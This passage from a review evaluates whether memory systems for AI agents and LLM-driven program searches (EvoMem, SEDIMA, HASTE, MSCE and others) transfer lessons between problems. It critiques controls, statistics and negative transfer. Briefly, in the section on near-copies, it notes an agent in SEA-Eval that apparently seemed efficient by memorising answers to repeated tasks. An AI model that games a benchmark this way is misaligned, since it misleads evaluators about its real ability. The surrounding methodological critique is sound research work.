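Explanations for a higher score are harder to trust, because a change may help for several reasons at once. A long run can help here if the system removes the supposed cause and checks whether the benefit disappears, instead of measuring the same benefit thousands of times. This could make one problem far more informative than the variance formula suggests, but the system would still need some reason to think that the same cause operates in other problems.

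*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) offers some indirect support. Coding agents benefited more from abstract insights than from records of earlier work, which sometimes led them to copy commands that failed on the new task. But an abstract lesson does not necessarily identify what caused a result, and a wrong explanation stated in general terms could do harm on many problems. A study could examine this by comparing rules that an agent draws from a single episode with rules that it uses only after several episodes support them. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) includes both kinds of memory among the ten set-ups it compares.

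### Testing a claim of transfer

These replies show that a system could learn something general from one problem, but whether it has done so depends on how it performs on new ones. Better results with a memory from earlier runs are not enough by themselves, because they have several possible explanations. Six controls help to separate them:

- A *cold start* rules out the possibility that the base model would have done just as well without earlier experience. The system should still be able to fill its memory during the new run, as in the cold condition that Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) use in *SEDIMA*. Otherwise the comparison mixes transfer with within-problem memory.
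- *Random memory* gives the system stored notes without regard to their relevance, in the same quantity. It tests whether any extra text in the prompt would have changed the result.
- *Generic advice* is a page of sensible suggestions that somebody wrote without seeing the earlier runs, such as trying several starting points. If it works as well as the memory, the system may only have needed a reminder of what the base model already knew.
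- *Memory from another field* shows how specific the useful experience is. If notes from graphics code help with circle packing as much as notes from other packing problems do, the gain probably comes from general habits, such as avoiding crashes, and not from knowledge of packing.
- *Equal total computation* rules out the explanation that the system with a memory simply had more chances. The total includes the earlier runs and the model calls for writing and retrieving notes.
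- *Held-out families* keep whole groups of related problems out of the system's experience. They rule out the reuse of an answer, or a slightly altered answer, from a near-copy of the test problem.

The need for a random-memory control varies a lot between tasks. *MemDelta* (Wang, 2026) tested models on questions about long chat histories. Accuracy was 2.2% with no history, 3.2% with random passages and 47.2% with passages retrieved by a simple search, so the content clearly mattered. In *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (2026), by contrast, no retrieval method beat irrelevant filler of the same length. Without the filler comparison, some of the retrieved memories might have looked useful.

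*MemDelta* also shows why a comparison should change one thing at a time. Mem0, a commercial-style memory system, led a simple search through the chat history by about 11 percentage points. When Wang changed only the component that the simple search used to match questions with passages, Mem0 fell 1.2 points behind the simple search. A comparison between a warm start and a cold start should therefore use the same model, tools and retrieval method for both.

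A fair budget depends on what the test is for. Researchers can test whether experience transfers at all by giving a system the same budget on the new problem with and without earlier experience, but to judge whether the experience is worth having, they also need to count the cost of the earlier runs. If those runs cost $500 and save $10 on each new problem, they pay for themselves after 50 problems. *Hippo* (2026) proposes plain repeated attempts as a baseline for agents that learn from experience. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares rewriting an agent's scaffold with spending the same budget on independent attempts or on revising earlier ones.

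Near-copies of a problem are easy to miss. *SEA-Eval* (2026) describes an agent that seemed to become extremely efficient when it repeated identical tasks, probably because it had memorised the answers. *Evolver* (2026) prioritises experience from the same task, so it presents its results as evidence about reuse, not about unseen tasks. Qiu split the GSM-Symbolic templates into two parts within each level of difficulty, then found that most of the original questions behind one part also appeared in the other at a different level. The overlap barely changed the main result, but a system with a memory could have exploited it. For discovery systems, the kissing number problems in 11 and 12 dimensions should count as one family.

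Researchers should also report results for each problem, since an average can hide worse performance on some of them. In *FinEvolveBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, methods for learning from experience did not consistently beat a system without them, and some made performance worse. In *Hippo*, a memory that kept growing without consolidation helped at first, but performance eventually fell below that of an agent with no memory.

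The variance formula also applies to the test. Suppose a memory's true average benefit is 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between families of problems. A test on three families has a standard error of at least 0.058, so it could easily miss the benefit or even suggest harm. With 20 families, the standard error can fall to about 0.022. The contents of the memory are also a sample, because another set of earlier runs would have produced different notes. For this reason, the driving study repeated its comparison with several different pools of earlier experience.

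## Written lessons carried into new program searches

EvoMem and SEDIMA, both from 2026, write down lessons from one evolutionary search and add them to the prompts of later searches on other problems. The rest of the search stays the same, including how it picks programs to modify and how the evaluator scores them, so it is fairly easy to compare runs with and without the memory. Both papers report some of the controls needed to show that lessons transfer between problems.

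Volkov and colleagues built EvoMem on GigaEvo, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. Abaskohi and colleagues attached SEDIMA to OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

### From a mutation to a lesson

When the base model changes a program in an EvoMem run, it also writes a short description of each change, often with a reason. After the run, a language model reads these descriptions, skipping those for programs that didn't work. It decides whether each change contains a new idea, a revision of an idea already on its list, or a listed idea in different words. A typical run yields about 100 ideas.

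Only about 13 of them go into the memory that later runs can use. EvoMem favours an idea if it can identify where the idea entered the search, if the program that introduced it beat its best parent, and if few of that program's descendants got worse. The idea also needs further support, such as appearing in several nearby programs or spreading to later top-scoring ones. This filter makes a lesson less likely to rest on one lucky score, although all the evidence comes from one run on one problem.

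EvoMem records each idea on a card that describes the tactic, summarizes the task, explains why the tactic helped, and lists the programs it came from. Before adding a card, EvoMem searches for similar ones, giving the most weight to how each tactic works. A language model then stores the new card, discards it, or merges it with an old one. The model should merge two cards only if they describe the same mechanism. For example, two tips from circle packing would stay separate if one is about starting positions and the other is about final adjustments. If this is unclear, EvoMem keeps both cards. Writing the memory adds about 10% to the models' input text during a run.

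SEDIMA writes its lessons during the run and doesn't filter them. After every evaluation, it stores the scores of the parent and the new program along with the evaluator's report. A language model then writes one or two sentences about the type of change and its effect, without naming files or variables. For the first program on a problem, the model describes the main bottleneck instead. A run of 100 candidates therefore adds about 100 lessons, and a typical lesson comes from comparing one new program with its parent.

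SEDIMA groups similar lessons instead of merging them. It represents each lesson by an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A new lesson joins the nearest group if its similarity to that group is at least 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Otherwise it starts a new group. Each group's embedding is a weighted average of its members' embeddings. The weights come from FunSearch's formula for choosing clusters, with the score replaced by a lesson's average similarity to the others in its group and the temperature set to 0.1. If three lessons have average similarities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85, their weights are about 38%, 38% and 23%, so the least typical lesson has the least influence on which searches will find the group.

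SEDIMA gives a lesson more weight when it resembles other lessons, whether or not it led to a better program. SEDIMA never deletes anything, and Abaskohi and colleagues expect it to need a way of forgetting as its memory grows.

### From a lesson to the next prompt

Before each mutation, a language model picks the earlier tasks that look relevant, and EvoMem searches only the cards from those tasks. It compares the cards with the current program by keywords and by meaning, and can search again if the results look weak. At most three cards go into the prompt, as advice that the base model can ignore. EvoMem also records which cards it used, so it can check whether the new program beat its parents.

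SEDIMA selects lessons without such a task filter. It writes a description of the current program and its weaknesses, finds up to three groups of lessons similar to that description, and takes up to three lessons from each. A language model turns these into exactly three recommendations, which go into the mutation prompt. If no group is similar enough, the prompt stays unchanged.

Abaskohi and colleagues give an example from facility location, the problem of choosing which sites to open and which customers each one will serve. One program was 2.36 times as fast as the reference program and spent most of its time in CBC, a general-purpose optimisation solver. SEDIMA found a lesson from a scheduling task where switching to CP-SAT, a solver better suited to yes-or-no decisions, had helped. The next program used CP-SAT and was 3.99 times as fast as the reference.

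This looks like useful transfer between two different problems, but the new program also stopped after 30 seconds and accepted any valid solution it had by then, while the old one ran until it had proved its solution was the best possible. Abaskohi and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may explain part of the speed-up. A lesson written from this comparison could easily attribute the whole speed-up to the solver, and SEDIMA might then carry that mistake into later problems.

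### How much of the gain survives a change of benchmark

SEDIMA's tests used two benchmarks. AlgoTune measures how much a system can speed up numerical programs. Its score is the harmonic mean of the speed-ups, so a few very large ones barely affect it. For example, the harmonic mean of a speed-up of 1 and a speed-up of 100 is only 1.98. ALE-Bench LITE consists of ten programming contest problems for which a better solution is always possible.

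Abaskohi and colleagues tested SEDIMA with five base models in two search systems on AlgoTune and ALE-Bench LITE, with 100 candidates per run. SEDIMA improved the result in all 20 comparisons, by an average of 5.5% on AlgoTune and 6.6% on ALE-Bench LITE. Each result comes from one run, so any single comparison is weak evidence. The consistent improvement is more convincing, although the comparisons aren't independent because they reuse the same test problems.

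They then varied the source of the memory and averaged three runs for each condition. None of the starting memory came from the test problems.

| Memory at the start | AlgoTune | ALE-Bench LITE |
|---|---|---|
| Empty (cold start) | 1.67 | 1113.7 |
| From the other benchmark | 1.70 | 1146.5 |
| From other problems in the same benchmark | 1.75 | 1187.8 |

The share of the gain that survives the change of benchmark is

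(other benchmark − cold) / (same benchmark − cold)

More than half of the benefit disappeared when the lessons came from a different benchmark. The remaining benefit was 0.03 out of 0.08 (about 38%) for AlgoTune and 32.8 out of 74.1 (about 44%) for ALE-Bench LITE.

These percentages are rough. The AlgoTune scores have only two decimal places, so rounding alone could put the true share anywhere from 25% to 50%. The ALE-Bench figures are more precise, but they cover only ten problems.

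The cold-start figures also look odd. The cold system is supposed to fill its memory as it runs, but 1113.7 is exactly the average of the main ALE-Bench results for OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve with no memory (1094.3 and 1133.1). Similarly, 1187.8 is the average of the two main results with SEDIMA. Separate sets of runs would rarely agree this closely.

If the cold system actually had no memory, the gains from both warm starts would include the benefit of lessons written during the run, and the share that survives would be smaller. For instance, if those lessons added 15 points on ALE-Bench, the share would fall from 44% to 30%.

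Some of the same-benchmark gain might also come from lessons from tasks very similar to the test problem. AlgoTune includes separate tasks for finding the eigenvalues of a matrix in the real and complex cases, and several tasks that differ only in which differential equation the program must solve.

Abaskohi and colleagues included a random-memory control, which used all ten ALE-Bench problems and the first 20 AlgoTune tasks. On ALE-Bench, the average score was 1094.3 with no memory, 1102.6 with random lessons and 1173.6 with the full system. Random lessons produced only about a tenth of the full system's gain, and the pattern on AlgoTune was similar. This suggests that the choice of lessons matters, but the study did not test a page of generic advice.

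With GPT-5.4 in OpenEvolve, SEDIMA needed 55 candidates to beat the ordinary search's best score, which the ordinary search took 78 candidates to reach. Across the five models, SEDIMA needed an average of 32.3% fewer candidates. But Abaskohi and colleagues matched the runs by the number of candidates evaluated, not by total computation. SEDIMA can use three model calls per candidate, one to write the recommendations, one to write the program and one to write the lesson. At that rate, 55 candidates take 165 calls, compared with 78 for the ordinary search, not counting the earlier runs that filled the memory. The extra calls would be worthwhile if each evaluation took hours, but much less so if model calls were the main expense.

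### EvoMem's gains and the runs it slowed

Volkov and colleagues compared pairs of runs, one with EvoMem's memory and one without. In the table below, a speed-up of 2 means the run with memory needed half as many candidates to reach the other run's final score. A speed-up below 1 means memory slowed the search. The ranges show the lowest and highest results among the pairs.

| Benchmark | Average gain (range) | Average speed-up (range) |
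|---|---|---|
| Packing 32 circles | 5.2% (0.5 to 9.3) | 9.3 (3.3 to 22.0) |
| Packing 26 circles | 5.9% (0.3 to 17.1) | 5.1 (0.31 to 9.0) |
| Packing hexagons | 3.7% (0.4 to 6.9) | 5.8 (0.75 to 12.5) |
| Placing points (Heilbronn) | 3.9% (0 to 8.6) | 6.0 (0.31 to 16.2) |
| Kissing number, 12 dimensions | 0% (0 to 0) | 6.8 (6.2 to 7.4) |
| AlgoTune | 7.9% (6.2 to 9.6) | 8.6 (0.82 to 16.3) |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | 16.9% (0 to 65.9) | 3.4 (0.05 to 9.0) |
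| HotpotQA (questions about several documents) | 11.8% (5.2 to 27.4) | 5.8 (1.3 to 12.0) |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 2.4% (2.3 to 2.6) | 2.7 (1.9 to 3.5) |

No run with memory ended with a worse score than the paired run without it. But memory slowed at least one run on five of the nine benchmarks. In the worst case, on KernelBench, the run with memory needed 20 times as many candidates.

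The average speed-ups overstate the benefit of memory because they are averages of ratios. If memory makes one run four times as fast and another four times as slow, the ratios are 4 and 0.25, and their average is 2.1, even though the two effects cancel out. On three benchmarks, the average speed-up is halfway between the lowest and the highest, which suggests that each had only two pairs of runs.

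The lessons often came from problems very similar to the test problems, such as the kissing numbers in 11 and 12 dimensions, or packing 26 and 32 circles. HotpotQA and HoVer each served as both a source of lessons and a test. Volkov and colleagues removed every lesson that came from the benchmark under test, but they seem to have excluded only lessons from the same task, since a run on one AlgoTune task used lessons from two others. If they treated circle packing the same way, the search for 32 circles could use what EvoMem had learned from packing 26.

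Some searches reused lessons from other problems. A search for better HoVer prompts used the idea of spelling out hidden relationships and checking them with concrete tests, an idea that probably came from school arithmetic questions. A circle-packing search used a method from the Heilbronn problem for spreading points apart.

The most careful test of EvoMem was on packing 32 circles, with five runs for each version. The version without memory scored 2.8151 on average, and the best known score is 2.9370. Volkov and colleagues measured how much of the gap between these two scores each version closed.

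| Version | Average score | Gap closed | Worst run | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 2.8151 | 0% | 2.7388 | 2.9061 |
| Random memory | 2.8219 | 5.6% | 2.7538 | 2.8900 |
| Simple retrieval | 2.8379 | 18.7% | 2.4426 | 2.9370 |
| No task filter | 2.8714 | 46.2% | 2.6683 | 2.9352 |
| Generic advice | 2.8805 | 53.7% | 2.7877 | 2.9228 |
| Full EvoMem | 2.9338 | 97.4% | 2.9278 | 2.9370 |

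The worst run with the full system beat the best run with generic advice. This is good evidence that, on this problem, EvoMem's lessons contained something that generic advice did not. But some of those lessons may have come from packing 26 circles, so the result doesn't show that lessons from less similar problems would work as well.

Generic advice, which used no earlier runs, still achieved about 55% of the full system's gain, though individual runs varied so much that the true figure could be quite different. Even so, this result makes the lack of a generic-advice control in the SEDIMA study more important. SEDIMA kept roughly 40% of its gain when the lessons came from another benchmark, but generic advice might have done equally well.

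The versions with weaker selection also had the worst single runs. With simple retrieval, which left out the full procedure for ranking cards, one run scored 2.4426, far below any run without memory. This may be bad luck, but a poorly chosen lesson could also have sent the search in the wrong direction.

Volkov and colleagues also checked how often the base model used the ideas that EvoMem retrieved. An automated audit compared each new program with its parents and counted an idea as adopted if the new program introduced it or clearly strengthened it. The model adopted 4.05% of the retrieved ideas, compared with 0.25% of ideas chosen at random from the same memory. It adopted at least one retrieved idea in 136 of 1,442 programs, or about 9%.

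The base model ignored most of the advice, but it ignored irrelevant advice far more often. A low adoption rate doesn't mean the memory had little effect, because one useful change can pass to all of a program's descendants. The audit also excludes ideas that the parent program had already fully used.

In runs with memory, 47.9% of the mutations that used retrieved cards produced a valid program, compared with 40.2% of the others. Some of EvoMem's benefit may come from producing fewer broken programs, but this wasn't a controlled comparison, since the two kinds of mutation may have started from different programs.

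### Carrying the code or the idea behind it

A system could also carry over a finished program and let the model adapt it. *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compared this with carrying over written knowledge, in searches for rules that help solve routing problems.

Nguyen and colleagues' code-first search evolves programs and draws written lessons from the results. Their knowledge-first search evolves written design principles, and the model turns each principle into a program to test it. The researchers put the final program from the code-first search, or the final principle from the knowledge-first search, into every prompt of a new search and told the model to use it as inspiration.

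Most of the transfer was from the travelling salesman problem to three delivery problems. In one, the vehicles have limited capacity. In the others, they don't have to return to the depot or have a maximum route length. For the travelling salesman problem itself, the earlier search had used a different method of building routes. Nguyen and colleagues tested each problem at three sizes and measured how far each result was from the best one, as a percentage. Averaging their results over all twelve combinations of problem and size gives these figures:

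| Type of search | What it carries over | Gap from scratch | Gap with transfer | Transfer helped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | Code | 7.1% | 8.8% | 6 of 12 |
| Evolutionary | Written knowledge | 4.2% | 5.8% | 3 of 12 |
| Tree search | Code | 6.1% | 6.9% | 4 of 12 |
| Tree search | Written knowledge | 5.0% | 4.1% | 6 of 12 |

Starting from scratch was better on average in three of the four rows. Across all 48 comparisons, carrying something over helped in 19 and hurt in 29. The largest loss was on 500-stop routes that don't return to the depot, where carried code increased the evolutionary search's gap from 12.1% to 25.5%. On the same problem with 100 stops, written knowledge gave the tree search the best results of any method. The twelve combinations cover only four problems, so a few good or bad transfers strongly affect these totals.

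Nguyen and colleagues conclude that written knowledge adapts better than code in most cases. Searches with carried knowledge beat searches with carried code in 18 of 24 comparisons. But the knowledge-first searches also won 23 of 24, with one tie, when neither side carried anything over, so much of their lead seems to come from how the new search works rather than from what was carried into it. A fairer test would compare carried knowledge with carried code in the same kind of search.

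The change from each search's own starting level is more informative. On average, carrying code over increased the gap by about 1.3 percentage points, and carrying knowledge over increased it by about 0.3. Written knowledge did less harm than code, but it did not reliably help, even between closely related routing problems.

Nguyen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect written knowledge to generalise well. If losses are between 0 and 1 and each search finds the option that does best on its n training instances, the expected loss above the best possible is at most

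knowledge-first: δ + √(I_K / 2n)

code-first: √(I_C / 2n)

I_K and I_C measure how much the final choice depends on the particular instances used in training. A principle is less detailed than a program, so I_K is likely to be smaller. However, the knowledge-first limit also includes δ, the most that performance could drop when a program is replaced with a standard program for the same principle. Suppose there are 100 training instances, I_K is 2 and I_C is 8. The code-first limit is 0.20 and the knowledge-first limit is 0.10 + δ, so the knowledge-first limit is lower only if δ is below 0.10. If small coding details matter a lot, δ will be large and this advantage will disappear. The result applies to new instances of the same problem, such as new delivery maps, but not to transfer to a different problem.

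### Knowledge from a larger model

In *FormuEvo*, Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2026) go a step further and remove the details of the original problem from the lessons before carrying them over. FormuEvo works on optimisation problems in which some decisions must be whole numbers. People can often write such a problem in several ways that have the same best answer but take a solver very different amounts of time. FormuEvo evolves the program that writes out the problem, and scores each program by how long a commercial solver takes on the result.

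Each of its lessons consists of a condition, a strategy and an effect. The condition describes the kind of problem and formulation in which the strategy was tried, which gives some indication of when the lesson applies. When the search ends, a language model summarises all the lessons as general knowledge.

To test transfer, Yuan, Peng and colleagues gave a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, the knowledge from every problem in their study except the one it was working on. The problems included routing, scheduling, packing, checking neural networks and a question from the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5.4-nano had trouble improving on the standard formulations without this knowledge, but came close to the results of the larger GPT-5.4-mini when given it.

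This is encouraging, but the knowledge came from a more powerful model, so GPT-5.4-nano may have benefited from what that model already knew about optimisation as well as from what happened in the earlier runs. One way to test this would be to give the small model generic advice from the larger one instead.

FormuEvo's memory also helped within a run, though less than detailed feedback from the solver. On the hardest travelling salesman instances, the full system's best formulation took 3.9 seconds to solve. Removing the memory raised this to 4.7 seconds, and removing the step that diagnoses why a formulation is slow raised it to 6.5 seconds. For job scheduling, the corresponding times were 15.4, 16.3 and 18.0 seconds.

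### What the lessons were about

Most of the lessons that reached new problems were tactics for writing a better program, and many of them saved computation. A search on power control, for instance, used lessons from financial portfolio problems about calculating fixed quantities once in advance, reusing memory, and checking less often whether the answer has settled. Another search used cached templates and compact storage for matrices that are mostly zeros.

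Other lessons were about how to search. For the packing problems, they included using well-spread starting positions and methods such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse arrangement so that the search can escape a local optimum (a solution that no small change improves). Anyone who has taken a course on optimisation would know these techniques, so the memory may mostly have provided useful, well-timed reminders rather than a new understanding of the problem.

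A few lessons were about which direction to take within a problem. The lesson on one EvoMem card is to avoid writing custom code for a graphics chip when the manufacturer's routine is faster, and to write it only where combining several operations would save time. SEDIMA's description of the main bottleneck also suggests where to direct effort. These lessons come closer to research judgment because they can steer a search away from work that is unlikely to help.

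None of the published example lessons is about which problem to work on, whether the evaluator measures the right thing, or when to give up. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate successful reuse, so the full memories may cover a wider range. But lessons on these three topics are unlikely, because EvoMem and SEDIMA learn mainly from how program changes affect the score, after a person has chosen the problem and the evaluator.

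Lessons about when to stop would be the easiest of these to add, because SEDIMA already stores the step number and scores for every attempt. A language model could review past runs and note how long they went without improving before a breakthrough or before the budget ran out. SEDIMA currently prompts only for bottlenecks, changes and their effects.

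## Lessons carried between machine learning and coding tasks

EvoMem and SEDIMA retrieve lessons by comparing them with the program about to be changed. HASTE, the agent that Kim and colleagues built for machine learning competitions, sets in advance how widely each lesson applies. When a competition ends, MARS discards its warning against averaging strong models with weak ones. HASTE learned nearly the same lesson while classifying photos of dogs and cats, and kept it for every later competition.

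### How HASTE sorts its lessons

HASTE stores its lessons as text files at three levels:

- *Global* lessons apply to any machine learning task. There are only five, including the one about averaging. Another is that a score no better than guessing usually means a bug in the training code and not a weak model.
- *Domain* lessons apply to one kind of data. HASTE has 19 for tables, 15 for images and 12 for text. One of them names the best language model to start from when classifying text within 12 hours.
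- *Competition* lessons apply to one dataset. There are 108 of these, such as a warning that certain measurements of crystal structure make predictions worse when there are few crystals to learn from.

An agent working on images gets the global lessons and the image lessons. It gets competition lessons only when it repeats the same competition.

After each competition, the language model reviews all the experiments and writes two to five lessons, covering failures as well as successes. All lessons start at the competition level. After a round of competitions, the model compares the new lessons with its existing domain and global lessons. It drops those that are obvious or already covered, keeps those specific to one dataset at the competition level, and promotes the rest to the domain or global level. If two lessons contradict each other, HASTE keeps both and notes when each one holds. For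 example, combining models helps if their predictions differ enough, but hurts if a weak model drags down a strong one.

The model is instructed to promote at most half of the new lessons and to remove competition names, dataset names and exact scores. For example, a note that one competition's score reached 0.9997 might become a general rule that more refinement brings little once a score is close to the maximum.

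HASTE can promote a lesson without evidence from a second competition. The global lesson about averaging came from a single competition, so the model had to use its prior knowledge of machine learning to judge how far the lesson applied. Kim and colleagues haven't measured how often such judgments are correct. Some lessons are also based on very little evidence. In one domain lesson for images, the share of changes worth keeping is given as 100%, but only three changes were tried.

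### From nine medals to seventeen

Kim and colleagues tested HASTE on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and allowing 12 hours for each attempt. In each competition, the agent tries three different approaches, refines the best of them step by step, and undoes any change that lowers the validation score. It also refines the runner-up for a few steps in case the first choice was wrong.

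HASTE won medals in nine of 22 competitions on its first attempts. It then retried the other 13, using the global and domain lessons it had collected, and won medals in eight of them. This brought the total to 17, or 77.3%, close to the 80.3% that MLEvolve achieved with Gemini 3 Pro. The runs with more lessons also needed fewer steps to reach their best score, 7.8 on average compared with 16.3.

The improvement in medals is weaker evidence than it looks, because repeating only the failures can never lower the total. If a second attempt without lessons had a 30% chance of a medal, about four of the 13 failures would turn into medals anyway. This probably happened to HASTE in a competition on detecting eye disease. It won nothing on the first attempt and gold on the second, when it had 55 lessons, but it also won gold in a separate test with no lessons.

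The first attempts weren't true cold starts either, since HASTE already had between 5 and 59 lessons when it made them. The lessons for a second attempt could also include some that HASTE had drawn from its first attempt at the same competition and then promoted. Any such lessons would still come from that competition, even with its name removed. A better test would use competitions HASTE had never seen and run each one with and without the lessons.

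ML-Master 2.0 comes closer to this because it practised on other Kaggle competitions before its test. On the public leaderboard that Kim and colleagues cite, it won medals in 75.8% of the MLE-bench Lite competitions, using DeepSeek V3.2 and 24 hours per competition. Measuring how much the practice contributed would require comparing this score with the same agent's score without it.

### Sorted and unsorted lessons

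Kim and colleagues also compared three ways of using HASTE's full collection of 159 lessons on eight competitions.

| Lessons in the prompt | Average number | Medals | Average test score | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for the right level and type of data | 37 | 8 of 8 | 0.949 | 2.27 million |
| All of them | 159 | 5 of 8 | 0.910 | 3.78 million |
| None | 0 | 5 of 8 | 0.893 | 1.86 million |

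The agent with all 159 lessons used twice as many tokens as the agent with none but won no more medals. Its average score was slightly higher, but almost all of that difference came from one competition. The extra lessons could also mislead it. In a competition on toxic comments, it kept trying a large language model that didn't fit in the computer's memory. The agent without lessons chose simpler models and scored higher.

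The perfect result for sorted lessons is harder to trust. All eight of its scores match HASTE's scores in the main test to three decimal places. Separate runs would almost never agree this closely, so these are probably the same runs. One of them went through 18 rounds of refinement in the main test, although the limit in this comparison was 11. HASTE won a medal in all eight competitions in the main test, so if the runs are the same, a perfect result was certain before the comparison began.

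Even if the runs were new, the sorted lessons included competition lessons from earlier attempts at the same eight competitions. Kim and colleagues found the largest gaps on harder or more unusual competitions, where these lessons gave the agent a starting point known to work. That would be useful experience with the same problem, but it isn't cross-problem transfer.

### Four ways to record the same experience

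*Memory Transfer Learning* has a cleaner design, because the memory for each test comes only from other benchmarks. The study used six: two sets of short programming problems, a set of real software bugs, a set of command-line tasks, a set of astrophysics papers to replicate, and MLGym-Bench, which consists of machine learning research tasks. A coding agent using GPT-5-mini first worked through all of them. A language model then turned each attempt into a memory, and the researchers compared four forms:

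- A *trajectory* is the complete list of commands the agent ran, with their outputs.
- A *workflow* is a short sequence of commands with the goal it serves.
- A *summary* describes the task, what the agent did, and why it succeeded or failed.
- An *insight* is a piece of general advice that mentions no specific files or details.

Before each new task, the scaffold found the three most similar memories and put them in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

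| Memory | All six benchmarks | Machine learning research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 66.7% |
| Trajectories | 53.4% | 58.3% |
| Workflows | 53.8% | 58.3% |
| Summaries | 54.6% | 66.7% |
| Insights | 56.0% | 75.0% |

The more abstract the memory was, the more it helped overall. Insights also helped two other models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder, though by only 2.6 and 1.8 percentage points. The gains were smaller when the agent had only one attempt at each task, with insights adding 1.9 points for GPT-5-mini instead of 3.7.

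The machine learning research results come from very few tasks, which makes small differences look dramatic as percentages. The percentages fit a set of 12 tasks, so the agent solved eight without memory, nine with insights and seven with trajectories. Out of 36 attempts in each condition, 21 succeeded without memory, 23 with insights and 19 with trajectories. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

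The insights mostly helped with working habits. GPT-5 classified how the memory had contributed to the tasks that the agent solved only with insights. Algorithm suggestions accounted for just 5.5%. More often, the memory prompted the agent to inspect files before editing them, make small changes, write its own tests, or follow the required output format. In one case, advice from a programming contest to write quick tests helped the agent fix a bug in Django, a widely used web framework.

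These habits are useful in almost any coding task, but they are general coding competence more than research judgment. The main comparison is with an agent that has no memory, so a page of generic advice about testing and careful editing might have given much of the same benefit.

### Three causes of negative transfer

The study also identified three main causes of failure on tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it. It describes several of these failures without assigning them to causes, but each cause has one that fits it reasonably well.

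One cause is anchoring on a case that only looks similar. A stored trajectory from a house-price prediction task included a command with an option that the installed version of a software library didn't accept, along with the resulting error message. The agent used this trajectory to guide its first steps on a new task, but followed it too closely and got an error of its own. An insight from the same benchmark, by contrast, advised adapting to changes in software libraries.

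A remembered check can also give false confidence. In one machine learning task, the agent had to submit five trained versions of a program that finds its way through mazes. It retrieved advice to check that all the necessary files exist before starting a resource-intensive experiment. The agent treated this as a reason to do only a short trial run, and the task failed. The advice was abstract and correct, but the agent used the check as a replacement for the full experiment instead of a step before it.

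The third cause is applying a good habit where it doesn't fit. In one task, the agent had to complete an existing C++ program that converts a person's age into years on other planets. It remembered that writing a whole file in one command had worked well for a program in the language R, so it overwrote the C++ files without checking how they were organised, and the task failed. In the R task, the agent had to create a new file, so there was nothing to overwrite.

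### A PDF skill for two jobs

Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, found a similar problem in office work. Their benchmark, AFTER, has 382 tasks for six professional roles. Agents can use written instructions, called skills, for things like handling PDF files or querying databases. A language model can improve a skill by studying how agents performed with it.

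The researchers improved the PDF skill separately for project managers and data scientists. Each version raised results on tasks from its own role, by 11.7 percentage points for project managers and 6.2 for data scientists. When the researchers swapped the two versions, results fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Both roles work with PDFs, but project managers mostly need to summarise them for executives, while data scientists need to extract data from them. These results cover only one skill and two roles, so they show that such losses can happen but not how common they are.

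A skill can also become too specialised within a role. Belikova and colleagues tested five ways of improving skills for PDF files, spreadsheets and presentations. Large gains in training were a poor guide to performance on new tasks. When one method, EvoSkill, learned from a single task, its score rose by 14.9 points on that task but fell by 2.7 on new ones. Another method, MemP, gained 13.9 points in training but only 2.5 on new tasks.

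*From Memory to Skills* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more encouraging result. Its system, MSCE, collects experience in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering, and then uses it in another. This experience improved results in all six pairs of fields tested, by 2.56 to 5.13 percentage points.

Several differences between the two studies could explain this. The most important is that MSCE keeps learning in the new field before its test, so it can correct or replace a lesson that doesn't fit, while the agents in AFTER had to use the other role's skill as it was. The comparison system for MSCE also learns in the new field, but it starts with an empty memory. MSCE therefore has more experience in total, and part of its gain could come from the extra practice. To rule this out, the comparison system would need an equal amount of additional practice in its own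 field.

In AFTER, a revised skill replaces the earlier version, so useful general advice can disappear as the skill becomes more specialised. MSCE instead adds skills to a library and retrieves up to three that seem to suit the current task. If none applies, it looks for records of similar past work.

MSCE is stricter than HASTE about what counts as a general lesson. It writes a new rule only when at least two separate episodes of work support it. In an example from Tang and colleagues, an agent fails to install a Python package because a system library is missing, and later has the same trouble with a different package on another version of Linux. The two episodes support a rule to identify the missing library, install it with whatever tool that system uses, and try again. MSCE also records where the rule applies, in this case only inside containers (isolated software environments).

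Each skill has a reliability score as well:

reliability = (successful uses + 1) / (total uses + 2)

A new skill starts with a reliability of 0.5. One success raises it to 0.67, above the 0.6 that MSCE requires for regular use. If a new skill fails four times in a row, its reliability falls to 0.17, below the 0.2 threshold for removal from normal use. MSCE can therefore remove a skill that works in one field but not in another, although the skill may do some damage first.

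MSCE's gains are consistent but small. Its scores on programming problems suggest a set of 39 tasks, in which one extra solved task would raise the result by 2.56 points. Tang and colleagues were also testing their own system, and the six pairs aren't independent because several share a field.

### Five assignments in a row

These studies mostly compare performance before and after a single block of experience. If agents learn from their work, they should also improve over a long series of related assignments. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is a benchmark that tests this with 120 tasks, each made up of five assignments for the same professional role. An agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can keep notes and skills throughout the exam.

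Some later assignments require the agent to remember a user's preferences, a professional rule or a strategy that worked. Others use files or data from earlier assignments. An agent can reopen last week's spreadsheet and continue its work without having learned anything.

The exam tested 17 combinations of models and agent software, with either one submission per assignment or a second chance after feedback. The second chance raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. This gain may come from agents using the feedback to fix failed work or just from having another try, and it doesn't show that feedback on one assignment helps them with the next.

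The best system was Anthropic's Claude Code with the Opus 5 model. It passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. A simple calculation helps to interpret these numbers. If an agent has the same chance p of passing every assignment it reaches, it completes all five with probability p⁵, and the share of all assignments it passes is

(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵) / 5
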